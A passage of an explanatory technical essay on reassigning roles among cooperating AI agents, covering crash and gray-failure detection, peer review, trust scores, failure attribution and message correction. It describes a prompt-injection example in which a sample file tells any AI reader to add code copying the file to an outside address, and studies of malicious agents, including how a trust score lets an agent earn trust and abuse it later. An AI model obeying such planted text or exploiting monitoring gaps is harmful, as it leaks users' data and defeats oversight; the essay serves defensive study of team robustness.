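# Reassigning roles among cooperating AI agents: how it works, whether it makes teams more robust, and how it fails

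## Agents, roles and what it means to reassign them

Reassigning roles in a team of AI agents means changing which agent is responsible for which part of a job while the job is running. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with instructions, memory and tools, so it can take actions, such as editing a file or running a program, as well as produce text. A role is the set of responsibilities, instructions, tools and permissions that one agent holds. Teams split work into roles because a single agent performs poorly when it has to do everything. *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, a survey of the field (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), attributes this to conflicting instructions, conflicting objectives and competition for space in the model's context, which is the text it can take in at once.

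For example, a team of four agents might be building a small program that reads a file of household expenses and prints the total for each month. The planner divides the job into three functions, one to read the file, one to add up the amounts and one to print the result. The coder writes them and has permission to change the project's files. The tester runs the code on sample data and reports what breaks. The reviewer reads the code and approves or rejects it. An orchestrator, which may be another language model or a short script, assigns the roles and passes work between the agents. The coder fails after finishing the first function and writing half of the second.

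Some teams have no orchestrator, and their agents pass work directly to one another. Qi and colleagues point out that a central controller simplifies planning but can become a single point of failure. The example keeps the orchestrator so that it is clear who reassigns roles.

### The assignment as a function

In the notation of *DRAMA* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the function f_t maps each task to the agent responsible for it at time t. At the start, f_0(plan) is agent 1, f_0 of each of the three coding tasks is agent 2, f_0(test) is agent 3 and f_0(review) is agent 4.

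Suppose agent 2 fails at t = 5. With fixed roles, f_t = f_0 throughout, so f_t(add up) remains agent 2 however long the others wait. Reassignment lets f_t change, so the orchestrator can set f_6(add up) to agent 3, the tester, which is then responsible for adding up.

If the orchestrator knows the true state of every agent and switching has no overhead, a team that can change f_t never does worse than one that can't, because it can always keep f_t = f_0. Neither condition holds in practice, and most problems with reassignment come from the orchestrator's imperfect knowledge or the overhead of switching.

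The notation also omits what an agent needs to fill a role. Qi and colleagues distinguish tasks, the units of work, from roles, the positions that equip agents to do them. The coder's role covers three tasks, and it includes write access, a set of instructions and whatever agent 2 had worked out about the half-written function. Changing a value of f_t takes one line of code, but giving agent 3 everything it needs to act on the change takes much more.

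### Three ways for the coder to fail

In the simple case, agent 2 stops responding because its process has died or its network connection has dropped. A timer is enough to detect this kind of crash.

*MeshHeal* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) borrows the term "gray failure" from research on distributed computer systems to describe an agent that remains reachable and answers in the right format but has become worse than normal at solving some tasks. The drop has to last, since a healthy agent also makes mistakes. The paper's list of likely causes includes trouble in the service that runs the model, a corrupted or overflowing context, stale memory, a broken external tool and a change of the underlying model. For instance, the coder's context might overflow and lose the planner's note that all amounts are in cents, so that every function it writes from then on gets the amounts wrong by a factor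 of a hundred. A heartbeat, the regular signal a component sends to show that it is still running, won't reveal this, because the coder still sends every heartbeat on time. One bad function isn't enough to identify a gray failure either, because a healthy coder could have written it too.

An adversarial agent works against the team, either because somebody built it to or because somebody manipulated it. For example, the sample expense file might contain a line telling any AI that reads it to add code that copies the file to an outside address. This is prompt injection, planted text that a model mistakes for a legitimate instruction. If agent 2 obeys, the rest of its code may still be excellent and pass every test, so average quality, the natural measure for a gray failure, is a poor way to detect the problem.

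Failover means reassigning a role after a fault is detected. A team may also reassign roles for other reasons, such as when an agent is overloaded or the task changes, but faults are the main concern here.

### Four responses under one name

Papers use "dynamic roles" to mean different things. Qi and colleagues' category of dynamic role allocation includes systems that pick collaborators from a pool, systems that create new agents as the work grows, and systems whose agents specialise through reinforcement learning (training by reward). By this usage, a team chosen to suit the task could count as dynamic even if its f_t never changes after the start. At least four responses to the failed coder need to be distinguished.

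**Restarting the same agent** means that the orchestrator stops agent 2 and starts it again with the same model, instructions and tools, so the assignment f_t doesn't change. A restart can fix a dead process or a cluttered context, but not a bad instruction or a model too weak for the job. If the poisoned sample file is still in the folder, the restarted coder will read it again.

**Moving the role to an existing member.** Here f_t changes and the set of agents stays the same. Agent 3 already has some information about the project, but it now has two roles.

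**Creating a new agent with rewritten instructions.** The set of agents grows to include agent 5, and f_6(add up) becomes agent 5. Often the role changes along with its holder. This is easy to confuse with moving a role between members. The abstract of *MA-Mesh* (Lee, Kim and Woo, 2026) describes agents substituting for one another, but in the paper's procedure a separate "meta-agent" starts a new agent with a refined role description. If agent 5 then succeeds, either the fresh start or the better instructions could explain it.

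**A team can give one agent less influence without changing any roles.** *Resilience in Ambient Multi-Agent LLMs via Decentralized Bio-Autonomic Control*, by Darabi, Naik and colleagues, does this with a trust score. Each agent keeps two running totals for every peer, α for evidence of cooperation and β for evidence against it, and its trust in the peer is α/(α + β). Each assessment of the peer gives a danger score k, from −1 for safe to 1 for dangerous. The agent then adds σ(−ck) to α and σ(ck) to β, where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) and c is a scaling constant. With c = 1 and both totals starting at 1, trust in a peer that gets k = 1 every time drops from 0.50 to 0.42 after one assessment and 0.31 after ten, and never falls below about 0.27. Agents also average their trust records with those of randomly chosen peers, so a bad reputation spreads.

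Reducing a suspect agent's influence makes sense when several agents contribute to the same decision, such as five reviewers voting on one piece of code. If the team has only one coder, reducing that agent's influence leaves the function unwritten. If the other agents isolate the suspect completely, its role is left unfilled.

Strictly speaking, only moving the role to another agent and creating a new agent count as reassignment. Restarting an agent and lowering its influence are alternatives. Evidence that one of these four methods works is at best weak evidence that the others do.

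Darabi and colleagues also distinguish robustness from resilience. Robustness is the capacity to keep functioning under a known set of disturbances, while resilience is the capacity to absorb a shock, adapt and recover. If the orchestrator had two coders write every function from the start and kept whichever version passed the tests, the team would be robust against losing one of them. The team with one coder lacks that protection, but it is resilient if it detects the loss, gives the role to another agent and finishes the program, perhaps late.

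Reassignment is therefore mainly a means to resilience. Experiments tend to blur the distinction because a researcher who shuts agents down at random has chosen the disturbance in advance. A good score then shows that the team can recover from a foreseen fault, but not whether it would recover from an unforeseen one. A success rate alone also doesn't show how long recovery took. For MeshHeal, Chen and colleagues count the tasks that pass between when an agent starts to degrade and when it is removed, and between when it recovers and when it returns to normal work.

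### Where the idea comes from

Giving a failed worker's job to another is much older than language models. *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) describes a network of processors that share out work through bidding. A node with a task to place broadcasts an announcement giving the type of task, the conditions a bidder must meet, the information a bid should contain and a deadline. Idle nodes that qualify send bids, and the announcing node awards the contract. It then acts as the contract's manager, and the winner acts as the contractor. These are only roles, and any node can be manager for one task and contractor for another at the same time. In the expense program, the planner would announce "write the adding-up function", with write access as a condition, and wait for bids.

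If a contractor fails, its manager can detect the failure, announce the contract again and award it to another node. Smith made assignment a negotiation that can be repeated, and tied each contractor to a manager whose job includes monitoring it. He gives this repair only a sentence or two and offers no method for detecting the failure. His worked example, the start-up of a sensor network for mapping vehicle traffic, includes no failures.

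*Towards Flexible Teamwork* (Tambe, 1997) describes failures in simulated helicopter companies whose pilots were software agents in a military training simulator. In one exercise, the company halted and sent a scout ahead. The scout crashed into a hillside, and the rest waited indefinitely for its report. In another, the initial orders assigned nobody to scout, and the company also waited indefinitely. Tambe's group at first added a special plan for each new failure, but more failures kept occurring, so he built STEAM, whose roughly 300 general rules let the agents reason about teamwork themselves.

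STEAM makes explicit how the team's activity depends on its roles. In an AND-combination the activity succeeds only if every role succeeds. In an OR-combination one is enough. One role may also depend on another, as when everyone in a formation follows the lead helicopter. From these relations the agents can infer whether a member's failure matters. Where the failure of a single role makes the whole activity impossible, which Tambe terms a critical role failure, the team looks for a substitute:

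1. Find members, or groups of members, with the capabilities the role requires.
2. Rule out any whose existing commitments to the team are already critical.
3. Announce the substitution to the whole team.
4. Have the substitute drop old commitments that conflict with the new role.

The expense program is an AND-combination because it needs a plan, code, tests and a review, so the coder's failure is critical. The other agents' commitments are critical too, so on a strict reading STEAM would rule out the planner, the tester and the reviewer as substitutes and treat the repair as impossible. That is probably too strict for language-model agents, which can write a function and then go back to testing, whereas a helicopter can't be in two places at once. But the rule does account for what the team loses when a substitute leaves its old role, which a comparison of skills would miss.

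Tambe's teams had to find substitutes among their existing members. With language models, adding a member can take little more than writing a new set of instructions. In *AgentVerse*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2023) criticised earlier work for keeping agents' roles and capabilities rigid, and built a system that creates members this way. One agent, the recruiter, receives the goal and writes descriptions of the experts needed. Each description becomes the instructions for one agent. The group discusses what to do and acts, and then an evaluator, human or agent, compares the result with the goal. If the result falls short, the evaluator sends comments to the recruiter, which can change the group for the next round.

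AgentVerse thus let a model write and rewrite roles during a task. Its comparisons test the whole procedure, so they can't isolate the value of changing the group midway. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, GPT-4 alone with step-by-step reasoning solved 83.5% at the first attempt, AgentVerse with a single expert 87.2%, and AgentVerse with a group 89.0%. With the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, however, the group did worse than the single expert on two of three general tasks, largely because agents that had started with the right answer changed it after a peer's wrong feedback. AgentVerse is a forerunner of failover rather than an example of it, because it changes the group when the goal remains unmet, without first establishing which agent, if any, was at fault.

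### Detect, decide, choose, hand over

Reassigning the coder's role involves four steps, whether or not the system's designers name them. First, the team detects a problem through a timer, a run of failing tests or a complaint from the reviewer. The orchestrator then decides whether the role needs a new holder, since retrying with the reviewer's comments might fix the function, and a restart might clear the context. If agent 2 must lose the role, the orchestrator chooses a successor from the remaining members or creates one. The last step is the handover, which transfers the unfinished work, context, instructions and permissions to the new holder.

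The hardest step depends on the fault. A crash is easy to detect, but agent 2 can no longer explain what the half-written function was meant to do. After a gray failure, it can still explain the function, but its explanation may be no more reliable than the code. If agent 2 was adversarial, anything it leaves behind, including its notes, could pass the manipulation on to its successor.

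## Detecting that an agent should lose its role

An orchestrator that monitors the coder can miss a fault, leaving a bad coder in its role, or flag a coder that is fine. Detection recall is the share of faulty agents or outputs that the system flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of healthy ones that it flags. Any detector can reach perfect recall by flagging everything, so neither rate is very informative without the other.

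### Timeouts and heartbeats

A timeout limits how long the orchestrator waits for a reply. With a 60-second timeout, it treats the coder as crashed if the coder doesn't answer a request within that time. With heartbeats, the coder sends regular signals and the orchestrator counts the ones that fail to arrive. Tambe's helicopter company would have stopped waiting for its crashed scout if it had used either method.

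Neither method can distinguish a slow agent from a dead one, because the orchestrator's only evidence is the messages it has received. Suppose one coder died five seconds after the request and another will reply at the 61st second. At the 60th second, the orchestrator has received nothing from either. A second request doesn't help, since a slow agent may be slow to answer that too. Waiting longer would settle the matter only if every live agent were certain to reply within some fixed time, and language-model agents are not. The service that runs the model may queue requests when it is busy, a hard problem may need many times more reasoning than an easy one, and the coder may be waiting for a test suite that takes ten minutes.

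A shorter time limit therefore detects a failed agent sooner but causes more false alarms. Suppose one in 200 of a healthy coder's replies takes longer than 60 seconds, and that slow replies occur independently. With a 60-second limit, the chance of at least one false alarm over a job with 100 requests is 1 − 0.995^100, or about 39%. A ten-minute limit might remove nearly all of these false alarms, but the team would lose ten minutes whenever the coder had failed.

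Heartbeats help when the coder is slow to reply, because a separate part of its program can keep sending them while the model works. They show only that this part is running, so they miss gray failures. A network fault can also cut off messages from a coder that is working well. An orchestrator that acts when messages stop should treat the coder as possibly failed and allow for it to return, perhaps with a finished function, after another agent has taken over the role.

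### Review by peers

Detecting a gray failure requires checking the work itself. In MeshHeal, which has no orchestrator, agents check one another's work. Each agent has a controller, written in ordinary code, that passes work to neighbouring agents with the right abilities. Reviews quickly determine whether the team can use an output and, more slowly, whether the agent that produced it should keep getting work.

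The fast review happens before any other agent uses the output:

1. A neighbour in good standing that has the relevant ability scores the output from 0 to 1 in three separate calls. The median is the first score.
2. A median of 0.40 or less sends the output to a committee of two reviewers, and so does strong disagreement among the three scores (a standard deviation of at least 0.55). The two score it separately, read each other's explanations and score it again. The average of their second scores is final.
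3. If the final score is above 0.40, the team uses the output. Otherwise a procedure called Takeover begins, in which both reviewers write corrections and one of them merges these into a replacement. Nobody reviews the replacement.
4. The low score stays on the original author's record even if Takeover has repaired the work.

The disagreement rule rarely applies because the standard deviation of three scores between 0 and 1 can't exceed about 0.58. For example, an output scored 0, 0.5 and 1 has a standard deviation of 0.50 and a median of 0.5, so it passes even though one of the three calls gave it the lowest possible score.

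The slow process starts from the agent's shortfall, which is the average recent score of its normal neighbours on the same type of task, using the same ability, minus the agent's own score. The controller averages the last eight shortfalls to get x̄ and then computes

z = (x̄ − m) / max(m − p, 0.10),

where m is the median of the neighbours' own average shortfalls and p is their 25th percentile. So z measures how far the agent has fallen behind, relative to how much healthy agents differ among themselves. Nothing happens until there are three comparable observations. At z ≥ 1.2 the agent becomes "watched", which means that it keeps working but every output goes to the committee. Two consecutive values of z ≥ 2 make it "isolated", and it gets no more ordinary work. Ten tasks later it becomes eligible for a recovery probe, a real piece of work that the committee checks. A value below 2 makes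 it watched again, and a later value below 1.2 restores it to normal.

In Chen and colleagues' tests, healthy agents' outputs scored 0.89 on average and degraded agents' outputs scored 0.08, a shortfall of 0.81. If a degraded agent's earlier shortfalls were all zero, m is zero and the denominator is at its minimum of 0.10, the first bad output raises x̄ to 0.10 and z to 1.0, which has no effect. The second raises z to 2.0, and the agent becomes watched. The third raises it to 3.0, and the agent loses its work. But if an agent's scores had slipped by only 0.15, z would settle at 1.5. The committee would check that agent's outputs indefinitely, and the agent would never lose its role.

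The method depends on having peers to compare with. The expense program has a single coder, so MeshHeal has no reference score and leaves that agent's status unchanged. A fault that hits every coder at once also goes undetected, because the peers' scores fall together and the shortfalls stay near zero. This is a common-cause failure, which affects both an agent and its possible replacements. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison works only while the neighbours remain representative of healthy performance.

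### How MeshHeal performed

To test the system, the researchers needed agents with known abilities and faults. The usual method is to write an agent's abilities into its instructions, so they first checked whether this works. Across five models, telling an agent that it was unreliable outside its assigned abilities widened the accuracy gap between assigned and unassigned work by only 1.5 to 5.8 percentage points. An agent in the wrong role could often do the work anyway, which would hide routing mistakes.

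They therefore changed the models. A healthy agent ran on GPT-OSS-120B for work within its abilities and on the far smaller Llama-3.2-1B for anything else. A degraded agent ran on the small model for everything, including its reviews of other agents. The main test gave six agents reasoning puzzles (BBH), competition mathematics (MATH) and exam questions (MMLU-Pro). Every task needed two abilities, and three agents had each ability. The team did 252 tasks with all six agents healthy and then 252 more with two degraded. The researchers repeated this five times for each problem set.

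| System | Accuracy, all healthy | Accuracy, two degraded | Tokens per task, two degraded |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeshHeal | 83.1% | 83.9% | 51,000 |
| Symphony | 82.7% | 80.7% | 115,000 |
| SAC | 82.2% | 74.6% | 178,000 |
| RAPS | 80.0% | 65.3% | 48,000 |
| AgentNet | 72.9% | 55.7% | 43,000 |
| AutoGen | 78.7% | 42.4% | 15,000 |

Symphony and SAC produce several answers in parallel and combine them by voting. RAPS and AgentNet use past performance to change which agents get work, but they don't repair the current output. AutoGen passes everything through a central manager, which was one of the two degraded agents, so AutoGen's collapse mostly shows what happens when the manager degrades.

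MeshHeal's accuracy advantage over voting is modest. With a different pair of models, Symphony scored 78.6% after degradation and MeshHeal 78.2%. In a longer test on MATH, in which the two agents degraded and recovered at different times, Symphony scored 80.6% after the first fault and MeshHeal 81.2%. MeshHeal's token savings are much more consistent: it used about half as many tokens as Symphony in each of these comparisons.

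In the longer test, MeshHeal isolated one agent an average of 8 tasks after it degraded and the other after 12, with a range of 2 to 22 across the runs. Apart from probes, both stayed isolated until they recovered. They then took about 45 more tasks to return to normal status, roughly four to six times as long as MeshHeal had taken to isolate them.

Repairing the current output mattered as well as isolating the agent that produced it. On BBH, accuracy with two degraded agents was 90.0% for the full system, 86.5% with a single reviewer in place of the committee, and 84.4% without Takeover. Takeover corrected 15 of 32 wrong final answers and made one of 32 right answers wrong. If those 64 were all the final answers that went through Takeover, half of them had needed no repair. Takeover also replaced intermediate work in 137 tasks, of which 86% ended in a correct answer, but that figure doesn't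 measure how many of the replacements were correct.

Comparison with peers also did better than simpler rules. When the models were GPT-OSS-120B and Gemma-3-4B, a fixed score threshold isolated all four healthy agents. A cumulative-sum rule, which adds up an agent's deviations over time, isolated two of the four. With another pair of models, it missed one of two degraded agents. MeshHeal's rule isolated no healthy agents and missed no degraded ones with either pair. These counts are small, and the researchers chose the thresholds by trial to balance delay against false isolation. In networks of up to 576 agents, a third of them degraded, MeshHeal isolated every degraded agent, but the networks were built so that each agent had a neighbour able to review its work.

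The largest reservation is that the main fault tested is severe. Replacing a 120-billion-parameter model with a one-billion-parameter model produces work that reviewers score at 0.08. A coder that has only lost the note about cents would write clean, plausible functions that are wrong in one respect, and would probably be much harder to catch. MeshHeal also detected a milder fault, produced by using Gemma-3-4B, but that is still a far smaller model than the original.

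### How many flags fall on healthy agents

An audit found that the first review flagged 90% of outputs from degraded agents and 5.3% of outputs from healthy ones. The committee then reassessed the cases sent to it, which lowered these rates to 88% and 4.4%. This second review therefore removed some false alarms but slightly reduced recall.

The effect of a 5.3% false-alarm rate on reassignment depends on how common faults are. With two of six agents degraded and work shared equally, about 11% of first-review flags would fall on healthy agents. In a real team, faults should be much rarer. If 1% of 10,000 outputs come from degraded agents, the first review flags 90 of those 100 outputs and about 525 of the 9,900 from healthy agents, so about 85% of the flags fall on healthy agents. If 10% of outputs come from degraded agents, the share is about 35%.

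One remedy is to require flags from two reviewers. If the second reviewer had the same error rates as the first and their errors were independent, both would flag only 0.053² = 0.28% of healthy outputs, but also only 81% of degraded ones. At a fault rate of 1%, the share of flags that fall on healthy agents would drop from 85% to about 26%.

MeshHeal's second review was nothing like independent. An independent reviewer would clear about 95% of the first reviewer's false alarms, but the committee cleared 33%. It kept 95% of the correct flags. From these figures one can work out what requiring both flags would have achieved:

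| Rule | Degraded outputs flagged | Healthy outputs flagged | Flags on healthy agents if 10% are degraded | Flags on healthy agents if 1% are degraded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First review alone | 90% | 5.3% | 35% | 85% |
| Two independent reviews | 81% | 0.28% | 3% | 26% |
| First review and committee, as measured | about 86% | about 3.6% | 27% | 80% |

Some of the false alarms are harmless. The audit labels each output by whether the agent is healthy or degraded, and healthy agents also make mistakes. When both reviews flag a healthy agent's wrong answer, they are right about the answer, and the team should repair it. The flag is a false alarm only as evidence that the agent has degraded.

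The test's design explains more of the result. Three agents had each ability, so each author had only two possible reviewers, and a committee of two had to include the first reviewer. Once one of the three agents was isolated, a healthy author had only one eligible reviewer, so MeshHeal called that reviewer twice and counted the two calls as a committee. All the healthy agents also ran on the same model.

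Using different models as reviewers would help only a little. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used a panel of models to check product labels for online shops, estimates the number of independent votes in a panel as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. By this formula, its 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones. The correlation between errors was 0.53 for judges from the same model family and 0.34 for judges from different families. At those correlations, two reviewers from the same family are equivalent to 1.3 independent reviewers, and two from different families are equivalent to 1.5.

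Other panels show the same pattern. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges provided about as much evidence as 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones, and reports that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors. These panels weren't reviewing agents in a team, so the exact figures may not apply, but there is little reason to expect errors in code review to be independent.

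A better second check on the coder might be to run the function on an expense file with a known total, because a program that compares two numbers won't miss errors for the same reasons a language model does. The test loses this advantage if the tester calculated the expected total without the note about cents.

### Trust scores

MeshHeal judges an agent on its last eight outputs for a given type of task and ability. The trust score that Darabi and colleagues propose retains all past evidence. It starts with the danger score k, which an agent computes for each peer from three kinds of signal. Safe signals come from normal behaviour, danger signals from unexpected stress such as abnormal use of a tool, and attack signals from known patterns such as prompt injection. The agent adds up each kind until the combined total passes a threshold, and then calculates

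k = (w_D·C_D + w_P·C_P − w_S·C_S) / (w_D·C_D + w_P·C_P + w_S·C_S).

Here C_S, C_D and C_P are the totals for safe, danger and attack signals, and the w's are their weights. The totals then reset to zero.

Because k summarises a whole period, ordinary behaviour can outweigh an attack. If the coder's messages yield nine units of safe signal and one of attack signal, equal weights give k = −0.8, so the period counts as safe despite the attack. The attack weight would have to be nine times the safe weight just to bring k to zero.

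The score k then updates the running totals α and β by the rule given earlier. These totals define a Beta distribution, a standard way to represent uncertainty about a proportion. Trust is the mean of this distribution, α/(α + β). The amounts added to α and β always sum to 1, so every assessment carries the same total weight, regardless of when it was made.

Darabi and colleagues give no value for c and no starting totals. Take c = 4 and α = β = 1, which puts initial trust at 0.50:

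- After 20 safe assessments (k = −1), α is 20.64, β is 1.36 and trust is 0.94.
- One harmful act (k = 1) lowers trust only to 0.90.
- It takes 20 harmful acts in all to bring trust back to 0.50.

The same arithmetic protects a good agent from a single unfair assessment, which matters because so many flags are false alarms. But it works better for gray failures than for adversarial agents, which can do all their damage by copying the expense file to an outside address once. It also gives an agent a reason to earn trust and abuse it later.

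The rule for choosing actions adds to the problem. In the example penalty function that Darabi and colleagues offer, an agent planning to interact with a peer subtracts a penalty proportional to max(0, k)·(1 − T), where T is its trust in the peer. For a harmful act with k = 1, the penalty is 0.5 units for a stranger with trust of 0.50, about eight times the 0.06 units for a peer with trust of 0.94. The designers intended trust to soften isolated anomalies, but for some acts a team will get no other warning.

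Darabi and colleagues concede that the model struggles in changing environments because evidence accumulates indefinitely, and they leave decay over time to future work. A simple form of decay would multiply α and β by 0.9 before each update. With c = 4, an agent with a long safe record would fall below 0.50 after seven harmful acts, however long the record. It would also regain trust just as quickly by behaving well, and one mistaken assessment would lower trust in it more than without decay.

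Their experiments did find large benefits from sharing trust. In teams running GPT-4o with one malicious agent, the system identified that agent in 18% of runs without trust records, 73% when each agent used only its own records, and 94% when agents also averaged their records with those of peers. Across the same three conditions, the share of runs in which the malicious agent steered the group's decision fell from 65.4% to 15.2% to 1.5%. The paper reports no false-alarm rate for honest agents and no test of an agent that turned malicious after a long good record, the case where the formula is weakest.

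For the full system on GPT-4o, the paper reports identical results for two different faults, the malicious agent and random edits to a fifth of one agent's messages. In both cases, it reports a 4.8% loss of performance and recovery of 93.4% of that loss. This calls for caution, because the figures may describe one test rather than two.

### Tracing a failed task back to an agent

Sometimes a team discovers a problem only once the product is finished, as when the expense program runs but its monthly totals are wrong by a factor of a hundred. The team then has to work backwards through its log to find out which agent was responsible, a task known as failure attribution.

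*StepFinder* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines the root cause of a failure as the earliest step that, if replaced with a correct action while everything before it stayed the same, would have led to success. If the planner doesn't say that amounts are in cents and the coder then treats them as dollars, the planner's step is the root cause, even though the visible error is in the coder's function.

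Researchers measure step accuracy, the share of failures in which a method picks exactly the right step, and agent accuracy, the share in which it picks the right agent. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that agent accuracy is more forgiving because a method can choose the wrong one of the coder's ten messages and still correctly blame the coder. In reassignment, the blamed agent loses the role, and the pick of step determines how much of the finished work its successor can keep.

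The usual test of methods for finding which agent and which step caused a failure is Who&When, a 2025 set of 184 logs of failed tasks. According to *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026), 126 logs come from teams assembled by an algorithm and 58 from Magentic-One, a hand-designed team. *Spectrum-based Fault Localization for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that the best original results were 53.5% accuracy in identifying the agent and 14.2% in identifying the step.

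Step accuracy has since improved from a very low base. StepFinder converts each message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then uses a small neural network to score the steps, slightly favoring early ones. It found the right step in 29.6% of the algorithm-generated logs and 23.0% of the hand-crafted ones. Random guessing achieved 15.1% and 4.6%, and the best way of prompting GPT-4o without giving it the task's correct answer achieved 15.6% and 7.5%. AgenTracer and CDC-MAS have higher published figures on the algorithm-generated logs (37.3% and 36.2%), but both did slightly worse than StepFinder on the hand-crafted ones. StepFinder takes between half a second and four seconds per log, so a team could run it during a job.

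StepFinder is more accurate when it is allowed several guesses. With settings Zhu and colleagues chose for this purpose, its top three guesses included the right step in 64.8% of the algorithm-generated logs and 35.1% of the hand-crafted ones. That could save a human investigator a lot of reading, but it is a weak basis for removing an agent automatically.

*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (October 2026) traces how errors spread between agents and reports the best step accuracy on both parts of Who&When. Every method it compared identified the right agent much more often than the right step. A simpler variant, in which a language model screens the log directly, identified the right agent in 53.5% of the hand-crafted logs and the right step in 19.0%.

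Part of the difficulty is that the critical step in a failed run can be ambiguous. For *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three people annotated each of 486 failed runs. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, their agreement about the critical step was 0.91 for customer-service tasks averaging 29 steps and 0.67 for programming tasks averaging 120 steps. If people who study the whole log disagree about where a long programming job went wrong, a single answer from an automatic method deserves limited confidence.

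A newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, avoids this problem by creating the faults. *ReCast* (2026) describes it as containing 12,326 failed runs, each made by inserting an error into a successful run and kept only if the task then failed. The cause is known, but the insertion can leave traces. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that in the runs of one agent system, ALFAgent, no reasoning appeared after the inserted error. Choosing the last step with any reasoning located the error 99.7% of the time, without requiring any understanding of what had gone wrong. *DeFA* (2026) notes that some other runs in the benchmark have more than one acceptable answer.

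In a bachelor's thesis, Nguyen tried to identify which role caused a failure, rather than which step. The method, borrowed from software debugging, runs the same task many times and looks for roles whose activity correlates with failure. Nguyen ran a programming team 20 times on each of five tasks. The best version ranked the right role first on three of the five, but the labels used to judge it came from another language model, so the result measures agreement between two imperfect methods. The method also struggles with fixed teams, because when every role takes part in every run, participation alone can't distinguish failed runs from successful ones. And a team with one broken expense program usually can't wait for 20 more runs before deciding who should write the next function.

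If an orchestrator replaces whichever agent the attribution identifies, and the attribution is right in 53% of failures, then 47% of its replacements remove an agent that didn't cause the failure and leave the one that did. In the expense team, attributing the planner's omission to the coder means replacing a coder that had followed its instructions and losing the information it had about the unfinished work. The new coder makes the same mistake because it gets the same plan.

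Correctly attributing a failure to an agent doesn't establish that the agent should lose its role, because the attribution identifies only one decisive error, and reliable agents make those too. Who&When also contains only failed tasks, so it can't show how often a method would blame an agent when nothing had gone wrong.

Collecting attributions over many tasks, much as a trust score does, would keep a healthy agent from losing its role over one decisive error, but it wouldn't correct a consistent bias in the attributions. In Nguyen's example, a planner picks the wrong files, a coder edits them, and a third agent reports that the tests fail. If the attribution tends to blame the agent whose work reveals the error, each further mistake by the planner adds to the evidence against the coder.

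## Correcting an agent's output or replacing the agent

If the coder writes a bad function, another agent can fix the function and leave the coder in its role. This usually takes less work than replacing the coder, and it does less harm if the coder wasn't faulty after all. Replacement is worth the extra work only for faults that correction can't fix.

### Correcting messages while roles stay fixed

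Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, measured how much one faulty agent harms a team whose roles never change. They made agents faulty in two ways. With AutoTransform, a language model rewrites an agent's instructions so that the agent appears to do its normal job but slips in errors that are hard to notice. AutoInject instead alters an agent's messages before other agents read them. By default, it puts errors in a fifth of the lines of every message.

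The researchers applied both methods to six existing systems, running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The tasks were programming, arithmetic, translation and text evaluation. Each system had one faulty agent, and the other agents didn't know about it. Scores run from 0 to 100, and the drops are averages over both models and both methods.

| Structure | How work moves | Systems | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|
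| Linear | One way, from each agent to the next | MetaGPT, Self-collaboration | 23.7 points |
| Flat | Back and forth between equals | Camel, SPP | 10.5 points |
| Hierarchical | Between a lead agent and others that also talk to each other | MAD, AgentVerse | 5.5 points |

Huang and colleagues attribute the small drop in hierarchical teams to a lead agent that sees several answers to the same question and can discard a bad one. In MAD, for instance, two agents debate and a third judges. These teams are robust because they duplicate work, as a team would if two coders wrote every function from the start.

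The averages make the ranking look more certain than it is, because each structure has only two systems, each with its own prompts. On programming tasks with GPT-3.5 and AutoInject, MAD lost only 8.5 points, but AgentVerse lost 23.2, the same as the linear MetaGPT. For a more direct comparison, the researchers also built two four-agent teams and tested them on arithmetic. The team with a leader lost 6 and 8 points under the two methods, and the team without one lost 8 and 12. The test had 50 questions, so the teams differed by one question under the first method and two under the second.

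Which agent is faulty also matters. In AgentVerse, AutoTransform reduced arithmetic accuracy to 16% when only the solver was faulty, 14% when the solver and critic were faulty, and 2% when the solver and planner were faulty. Correcting the coder's functions one by one helps little if they all follow a bad plan.

Errors do more harm when they are spread across many messages than when they are concentrated in a few. On programming tasks with GPT-3.5, the six systems averaged 64.7 without faults, and 60.6 when AutoInject put errors in a fifth of the lines of one message in five. Tripling the share of altered messages lowered the average to 47.5, while tripling the share of wrong lines in each altered message lowered it only to 53.8. Other agents notice when a message is full of errors and ask for a correction. A coder that has lost the note about cents is closer to the more damaging case, because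 it gets one thing wrong in everything it writes.

Huang and colleagues then tested two remedies that change nobody's role. The Challenger is an extra instruction to every agent to check, before starting its own work, whether the message it has received contains deliberate errors. The Inspector is an additional agent that reads every message and rewrites the bad ones. The results for Self-collaboration, a team of an analyst, a coder and a tester, show how well this can work on programming tasks:

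| Remedy | No faults | AutoTransform | AutoInject |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2 | 43.3 | 40.9 |
| Challenger | 74.6 | 70.7 | 72.0 |
| Inspector | 76.4 | 74.4 | 67.7 |
| Both | 76.8 | 75.0 | 73.8 |

With both remedies, the team recovered 96.4% of what it had lost to AutoTransform and 93% of what it had lost to AutoInject. The paper's headline figure of "up to 96.4%" is therefore its best result, but even the weakest in the table is a recovery of about three-quarters of the loss.

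The test favored correction in two ways. The Challenger was told that a malicious agent was present, which a real team wouldn't know. The tasks were also short, self-contained functions, and all the agents ran on the same model, so a reviewer could often have written the function itself. But reviewers were still easy to mislead. In one example, the agents found a bug in some code but accepted the same code once it included a comment saying the bug was fixed.

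Correction also works only if the agent produces output, so the Inspector has nothing to rewrite when a coder has crashed. If the coder is running with damaged instructions, the Inspector has to fix each new message it sends.

### How MA-Mesh decides when to replace

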